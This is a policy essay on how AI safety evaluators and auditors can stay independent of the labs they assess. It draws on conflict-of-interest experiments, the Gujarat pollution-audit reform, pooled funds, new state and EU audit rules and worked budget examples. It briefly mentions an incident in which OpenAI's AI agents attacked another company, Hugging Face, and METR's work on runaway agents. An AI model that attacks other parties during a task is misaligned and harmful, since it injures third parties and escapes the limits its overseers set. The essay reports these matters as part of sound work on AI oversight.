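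The right to review a paper reduced trust the most. Barrios and colleagues also describe it as a right to block circulation, so participants may have been reacting to a possible veto. An evaluator that takes no money but lets a lab approve its report could lose more trust than one that takes a fee and controls its own text. That comparison is rough, because the fee and the review right appeared in different examples, and a lab's right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a veto. The trust gained by giving up the review right came almost entirely from economists, which suggests that specialists notice such terms more than the public does.

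Using private data reduced trust in a study by about half as much when the findings went against the industry. An evaluator therefore has a reason to find fault with the lab that gave it access, since criticising the lab can protect the evaluator's own reputation.

Economists were also more forgiving of ties in their own specialism. When an author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company in a merger case, trust fell by 23 percent among economists who study competition and by 39 percent among finance specialists. When the author had taken $1 million from a trading company, finance specialists lost less trust than competition economists did. AI safety researchers who know people at the labs may likewise underestimate how bad their ties look to outsiders.

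### No comparable experiment on AI labs

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge AI research after learning that a lab paid for it or supplied the model. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that American adults view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, but did not test the effect of funding. Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, predicted in ANU Reporter (2024) that people might start to associate AI research with industry interests. His own earlier American study had found that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust.

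Polling cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that Americans prefer assessment by independent experts to companies assessing their own AI systems, and even to direct government testing. That is encouraging for evaluators, but this support might weaken if people learned that the lab chose the experts and decided what they could see.

Respected partners may not help a lab win much public trust. Smithsonian Magazine describes experiments on food research in which people had trouble seeing a study as useful if a company took part, even as one of several collaborators. A consortium of an AI lab and famous universities could have the same problem. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same evaluation of an AI model and varying whether the lab paid for it, gave access or could redact it.

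### What a disclosure leaves out

Readers can learn from a funding note that a tie exists, but not how much it affected the work. Barrios and colleagues use a model to show why this matters. Suppose researchers test 100 claims that a safety measure works, and half are true. On average, a sound test confirms 40 of the 50 true claims and 2.5 of the 50 false ones, so about 94 percent of the confirmed claims are true.

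Now suppose a tie leads researchers to turn a share *u* of their negative results into positive ones. If *u* is 30 percent, they confirm 43 true claims (40 + 0.3 × 10) and 16.75 false ones (2.5 + 0.3 × 47.5), so only 72 percent of the confirmed claims are true. If *u* is 10 percent, 85 percent are true. A reader who knows about the tie is right to trust the confirmed claims less, but she can't tell how much less without knowing *u*. If *u* is 30 percent, she will trust the 43 true claims less along with the 17 or so false ones.

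Disclosing a conflict of interest may also lower readers' opinion of qualities the money could hardly have changed. *Disclosure of conflicts of interest may increase bias* (Smith, 2012) describes an experiment in which readers rated articles with declared conflicts as less important and original, as well as less believable.

In experiments on personal advice, people made the opposite mistake and corrected too little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. They earned less than guessers whose advisers did not disclose the conflict.

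*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a similar experiment with two dice games, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained if the player chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52 percent of players followed the advice, compared with 81 percent when they disclosed it. Disclosure made players trust the advice less, but they felt awkward refusing it because that might imply the adviser was corrupt. A congressional aide reading a think tank's report alone has no such worry, but she might if its author, whom she likes, briefed her in person.

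Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. In practice, bias is often unintentional, so a scholar with lab funding may believe everything she writes, leaving readers no lie to detect.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that people put less weight on advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, but only if both were clearly labelled and the conflicted advice was plainly biased. So a legislator reading a lab-funded paper may learn more from an independent paper on the same question than from a longer funding disclosure, though there may be no independent paper on an unreleased model.

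Poor disclosure also harms researchers who have no ties. Suppose readers would believe 60 percent of the claims in independent papers and 40 percent of those in conflicted ones, and they know that four papers in ten are conflicted but not which ones. They would then believe 52 percent of the claims in any paper, so independent researchers would lose eight points. Barrios and colleagues found that only 2 percent of the economists they surveyed thought academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly. Readers of social media research have similar grounds for suspicion, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one in five of the prominent papers they studied had authors, reviewers and editors who were all free of industry ties.

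### Three positions for an outside group

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, has refused corporate money since mid-2022. Its policy, quoted on Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute* page, rules out all corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". METR accepts access and free model use but no payment, while Epoch AI accepts payment for some of its work.

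| Group | What it can find out | Whom it can most easily persuade | What critics can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | What public records, interviews and released products reveal | Regulators, unions and people who already distrust the labs | It was always hostile to the industry and hasn't seen the internal evidence |
| METR | How unreleased models and internal safeguards work, within limits each lab sets | Officials who want technical evidence, and the labs' own staff | It needs the labs' goodwill |
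| Epoch AI | How models perform, plus what clients share | Researchers and companies that want measurements | Its customers include companies whose models it measures |

AI Now's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, examined how a few companies control the chips and data centres that AI needs, and what competition authorities could do about it. Vipra and West did not need an invitation from a lab to do this work. A group that relied on one of those companies for free computing might have found the subject awkward. AI Now also had contacts in government who were interested in such arguments, since West and AI Now's other leader, Amba Kak, had both advised the Federal Trade Commission.

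AI Now could not have written the METR and Redwood report on the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI held the transcripts. But METR could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. AI Now can investigate any question it likes, though with much less evidence.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch still published a disappointing score for OpenAI's o3 model, so a paid group can publish results unfavourable to its client. However, Epoch lost some trust among mathematicians over the secrecy of the original contract, and a good result for OpenAI on FrontierMath needs more explanation than it would if a foundation had bought the problems.

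Some groups lose far more than others by refusing lab money. METR has grown quickly without it, but few groups can attract donors on that scale. AI Now's policy covers money but not access, so in principle it could study a lab's internal records without taking payment, but a lab is unlikely to invite one of its harshest critics when it can choose someone else.

A lab can also put pressure on a group that has no ties to it. The Midas Project used public documents and former employees' statements to criticise OpenAI's leadership and restructuring in *The OpenAI Files* (2025). OpenAI had no grant or model access to withdraw from the group, but could still subpoena it.

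### The argument over cooperation

People who worry about severe risks from AI disagree about how closely to work with the companies building it. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote that the organisation needs to have "its finger on the pulse of frontier AI safety research". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid academic agreement that deeper access to models and companies allows more outside scrutiny. It also acknowledges that the secure auditing systems labs have put in place fall short of what is possible.

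The Hugging Face report is good evidence that cooperation can give outsiders knowledge they would not otherwise have. The evidence that it makes labs safer is more mixed. Anthropic changed some of its defences after government researchers found weaknesses in them. It also didn't release the early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against, though outsiders can't tell whether the advice made the difference. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, despite years of friendly contact with safety groups. OpenAI gave METR a narrower project than METR had asked for, even after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. In these few cases, cooperation seems better at getting labs to fix particular faults than at holding them to promises that would slow them down. Supporters of cooperation can reply that the labs would have behaved worse without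 it, but nobody can check this.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests. She has long argued that the AI safety movement is too close to the labs, and she favours public protest instead. Academic critics made a similar complaint about AI ethics before the current dispute. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites research that describes technology companies' support for AI ethics as a tactic for gaining social capital and a favourable public image, but it also cites evidence that industry-funded academics publish more and can study more novel subjects.

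Labs gain credibility from outside reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside assessment, counts this as a benefit, since favourable evidence from an audit could help clear a company in a lawsuit. This is reasonable if the company behaved well and the auditor would have reported any bad behaviour. METR met the second condition with its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026.

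Elmore's side has better evidence that cooperation softens criticism, because the Hugging Face investigators wrote that needing future access had affected their judgement calls. The Center for AI Safety could call Anthropic unsafe, while METR's staff would probably avoid such a sweeping statement. But a blunt verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. METR's criticism in May identified a specific weakness in Anthropic's argument that readers could check and the company could fix.

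Groups that work with labs and groups that refuse to can also make each other more effective. Campaigners who have never been inside a lab can cite what METR found there, and a lab has more reason to let METR in when campaigners are accusing it of hiding something. If every group cooperated, they would all worry about losing access. But without any cooperation, legislators would have little information about unreleased models beyond the labs' own accounts.

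### Independence from labs and from everyone else

A group that refuses lab money still needs other funding, and METR's critics point to its donors and shared beliefs instead. Barrios and colleagues found that participants' trust fell by 17 percent on average when they learned of an author's party membership and political donations. A foundation that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, or that technology companies have too much power, may raise similar doubts about the groups it supports.

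Public money can create conflicts of interest too. In the merger example, trust fell by 21 percent when the author had earned $400,000 as an expert for the US Department of Justice, compared with 36 percent when a private company had paid the same amount. Yet Barrios and colleagues cite a study showing that researchers affiliated with central banks report larger benefits from quantitative easing, the large-scale bond-buying that central banks carry out, than other researchers do. Readers may therefore worry too little about official funders. The British government supports METR because it wants AI to be safe, but it also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

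A rule against corporate donations can also allow gifts from personal fortunes. As worded, AI Now's policy excludes a gift from Google but not one from a foundation set up by a Google billionaire. Even METR's stricter rule, which covers lab employees, allows donations from some people who would get richer if a lab did well.

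## Rules that protect independence

A rule can remove a particular pressure on a group, such as the fear of losing next year's grant over a critical report. No rule can free a group from every outside interest, because somebody has to pay for research. Most of the rules proposed for AI evaluators come from older fields, especially accounting. Economists have tested several of them together in a large experiment on pollution audits.

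### Disclosure and caps

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, publishes its tax filings and accounts, and explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. The public copy of an American charity's tax return usually leaves out donors' names, so a dated list of gifts is more useful. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for example, shows that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund focused on AI, gave $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

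Disclosure prevents surprises like the one that upset FrontierMath's contributors, but a group that names its largest funder can still be afraid of losing it. A cap on any one funder's share of the budget reduces that fear more directly. With a cap of 20 percent, a group with a $1 million budget can lose at most $200,000 when a funder leaves. It might have to let one or two researchers go, but it probably won't have to close.

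A cap on one lab's share of a group's funding has to count model credits as well as cash. Suppose a group has $1 million in cash, including $150,000 from a lab, and also uses $400,000 of free credits from the same lab. The lab supplies 15 percent of the cash but 39 percent of the cash and credits combined.

Caps on the share of a budget that any one funder can supply are hard for new groups to meet, because they often start with one large donor. Caps also do little to limit the combined influence of funders with the same interests. Five labs could each give 15 percent without breaking a 20 percent cap, but together they would supply three-quarters of the budget, and none of them is likely to welcome a paper in favour of stricter liability. A second cap on the labs' combined share would help.

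### Publication, shares and jobs

A contract can prevent a lab from suppressing an unfavourable report by setting a publication date and giving the lab no veto. The lab may still be able to remove confidential evidence, as Anthropic can within agreed categories under its terms with METR. A right to publish also doesn't stop an evaluator from softening her report because she wants the lab to invite her back.

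A lab could close the accounts of people who test its released models without an invitation, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog from Princeton, reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted legal "safe harbors" for these testers. Such protection would make released models easier to study but would not give anyone access to unreleased ones.

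A ban on shareholding stops an evaluator from profiting when the lab does. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some of the people best able to assess models come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator that refused to hire them would lose a lot of expertise. It could instead keep them from working on their former employer's models until they have sold their shares. The ban doesn't cover the evaluator's donors, whose wealth may depend on the same shares.

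Waiting periods limit how soon people can move between labs and the organisations that assess them. If researchers can't join a lab until a year after assessing it, they have less reason to please a future employer, but they still have some, because they can wait out the year. The ban may also make it harder to recruit evaluators, since few people want to give up the option of a better-paid job. A waiting period before former lab employees can assess their old colleagues has a smaller downside, because they can work on other labs' models in the meantime.

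All of these rules still let the lab choose its evaluator and replace one it finds too strict. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses the evaluator comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

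The scheme already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories said they paid only about $480 on average for an audit. A proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two regions that were subject to these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

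- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the research project had raised.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

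Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates from boiler chimneys, they reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit, while the repeat visits found that 59 percent were. Auditors tended to put their false readings just below the limit, where the regulator was less likely to notice them.

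The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed system, so the difference can't be due to better auditors choosing to join the reform.

Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if readings followed a bell curve. The factories with the highest readings cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the factories.

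Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and a higher fee without repeat visits leaves room for bribes. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What would carry over to AI

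The experiment's most relevant finding for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently when factories could not choose or dismiss them. This reform doesn't require many evaluators. Even if only three groups can test a model for a particular danger, an independent body could pick one at random each year, and the lab could not drop a group whose results had embarrassed it.

A small field would still weaken the rule. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year, all doing the same standard job. AI evaluators are more specialised, so SecureBio, which works on biological risks, could not easily take over METR's investigation of runaway agents. A lab could also build good relations with all three candidates, since one of them would be chosen.

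Repeat checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a lab can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test. But a second team means more outsiders who know the lab's secrets. Many conclusions about AI safety are also judgements, which nobody can check by repeating a measurement. Two honest teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

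The improvement would probably be smaller too, because Gujarat's auditors often seem to have invented their numbers, while METR and Apollo Research have produced findings that labs did not want. The factories cut their pollution because an accurate report could lead to serious penalties, whereas a lab that receives an accurate but unfavourable report may suffer only some bad publicity.

### Funds that labs pay into

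In a pooled fund, labs supply the money but someone else decides who receives it. Gujarat's pool is only a partial precedent because the factories didn't pay into it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included both independent experts and people from AI companies. The Forum has since taken over management. No single company can pick a grantee, but the companies govern the Forum, so together they have more influence over the fund than when Meridian ran it.

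The UK's Alignment Project keeps labs further from the decisions because the AI Security Institute, rather than the contributors, oversees project selection. The project began in July 2025 with about £15 million from backers including British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. OpenAI contributed in 2026.

Contributors may still have some informal influence, since any of them can stop giving. The project's first expert advisers included Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who was on OpenAI's board. There is no evidence that this affected any grant, and OpenAI had not yet contributed. The institute also relies on the labs for early access to models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

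Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger fund specifically for assessing models. AI companies might each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10 to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

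A formula is better than voluntary gifts because it stops a lab from quietly giving less after a critical report. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should start the fund, and they don't say that companies should be legally required to pay. If membership stayed voluntary, an angry lab could still leave. A shared fund also doesn't protect work on topics that every contributor dislikes, and a field that relied on one fund would depend on the preferences of whoever ran it.

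### Independence rules in Illinois, California and the EU

Governments have begun to write some of these safeguards into law. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of labs, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table compares its law, SB 315, with California's AB 1405 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Illinois details come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly), and the California details come from the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

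| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab have an outside assessment? | Yes, every year from 2028 if its revenue exceeds $500 million | No. The law regulates auditors | Yes, if it has signed the safety chapter, with two exemptions |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The lab | The lab or other client | The lab |
| Which financial ties does it ban? | A financial interest of either side in the other, or payment that depends on the result | Any interest or relationship likely to impair independence, though a reasonable fee is allowed | It requires independence |
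| Does it restrict job moves? | No | Yes, before and during the audit | No waiting period |
| Who receives the report? | The lab, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days | The client | The lab, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

All three let the lab choose its auditor. In this respect Illinois resembles Gujarat's old system, in which factories hired and paid certified auditors and could look for more lenient ones. SB 315 bars a lab from tying the fee to the result, but an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report.

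Illinois adds public scrutiny, which could make lenient auditors easier to spot. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The auditor sees the unredacted documents that the lab publishes under the law. The lab can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a lab just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

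The Illinois bill does not define "financial interest", so it may be unclear whether the term covers a firm such as Accenture, which may own no part of Anthropic but expects to earn money by helping clients use Claude. California's wording also includes business relationships, so it would probably cover more such firms. California also bars auditors from assessing systems they helped to build.

AB 1405 is also more specific about jobs. A person who worked for the lab on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it, and nobody taking part in the audit may negotiate for a job with the lab. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so auditors can apply to work at a lab as soon as they finish auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards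 instead of AB 1405's independence rules. The registration requirement for auditors begins in 2029.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires labs to have independent external evaluators test their models (Appendix 3.5). A lab is exempt if it can show either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a lab may qualify more easily if it offers evaluators unattractive terms. The AI Office could guard against this by asking which evaluators the lab approached and what it offered them.

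### AVERI's audit levels and funding rules

Miles Brundage launched his auditing institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. AVERI runs pilot audits but does not plan to become a large auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scale from limited to very high, with deeper access and a more comprehensive assessment at each step. Labels like these would distinguish audits that are now commonly confused. A lab that allows a short test of a finished model and one that opens its internal records for months can both currently say that an outsider has assessed them.

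AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but accepts model credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* adds that some of its donors are current lab employees below executive level and that no donor provides a majority of its funding. METR has a stricter rule, which also excludes donations from those employees.

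Two of AVERI's other donors have an interest in audits becoming more common. Fathom sponsored California's bill on AI auditing standards, and the AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI systems. Their funding gives AVERI a reason to favour audits in general, but not to favour a particular lab.

MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested funding audits at a larger scale with pooled industry money and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". That is close to the Gujarat reform. AVERI is also considering an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors. Congress created the board after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. An AI board could fine auditors who do poor work or withdraw their accreditation, which would serve some of the same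 purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat.

AVERI has also tested a way to audit a secret model. In a 2026 pilot with Google, both sides first approved the code for the test. Google then put its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. AVERI sent in encrypted test questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This setup hid the questions from Google and prevented AVERI from copying the model.

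This method would have suited FrontierMath, because OpenAI could not have prepared a model for questions it never saw. It could also let a second evaluator repeat a test without learning the lab's secrets. But AVERI had to accept some Google code it could not inspect, and Google's services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. AVERI took no payment for the pilot. It gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. Better privacy technology therefore doesn't replace a right to publish.

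### Losing $800,000

A worked example shows how much the form of funding matters. Suppose one lab provides $800,000 of a nonprofit's $2 million budget, or 40 percent. The nonprofit spends $1.6 million on ten staff and $400,000 on rent, computing and other costs it can't quickly cut. It then publishes a report the lab dislikes.

A lab that funds a nonprofit through a direct annual grant can choose not to renew it. Suppose the grant provides $800,000 of the nonprofit's $2 million annual income. Without it, the nonprofit has $1.2 million. After fixed costs, $800,000 is left for salaries, enough for five people, so losing 40 percent of its income means losing half its staff. Savings of $500,000 would cover the gap for seven and a half months.

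Suppose instead that the lab had committed $800,000 a year for three years, and the report comes out at the end of the first year. The nonprofit then has two years to find other donors. If it increases its yearly income from other sources by $250,000 in each of those years, it will be $300,000 a year short when the lab's money ends.

The nonprofit might instead receive the same $800,000 from a $10 million pooled fund to which five labs contribute $2 million each. If the angry lab leaves, the fund shrinks by a fifth. Cutting every grant by the same percentage would take $160,000 from the nonprofit. It would lose more if the departing lab supplied most of the fund.

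| Arrangement | What the lab does | Yearly income lost | Staff the nonprofit can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yearly grant | Does not renew | $800,000 | 5 |
| Three-year commitment, one year in | Decides not to renew | Nothing for two years, then $300,000 | 10, then 8 |
| Fund with five equal contributors | Leaves the fund | $160,000 | 9 |
| Fund that gets 60 percent of its money from this lab | Leaves the fund | $480,000 | 7 |

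A three-year funding commitment from a lab protects a nonprofit best near the beginning. If the nonprofit publishes a critical report in the last months of the third year and the lab doesn't renew, the nonprofit will have little time to find other money, so its staff may become more cautious as renewal approaches. If the contract lets the lab cancel with 90 days' notice, the nonprofit is assured of only 90 days of funding at any point.

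With five equal contributors, the lab can take $160,000 from one critic only by withdrawing $2 million and hurting every grantee, which makes retaliation difficult and conspicuous. The nonprofit still depends on the fund's managers. If they reject its next application, it loses all $800,000, and the five labs may be unwilling to replace the money because they have already paid into the fund.
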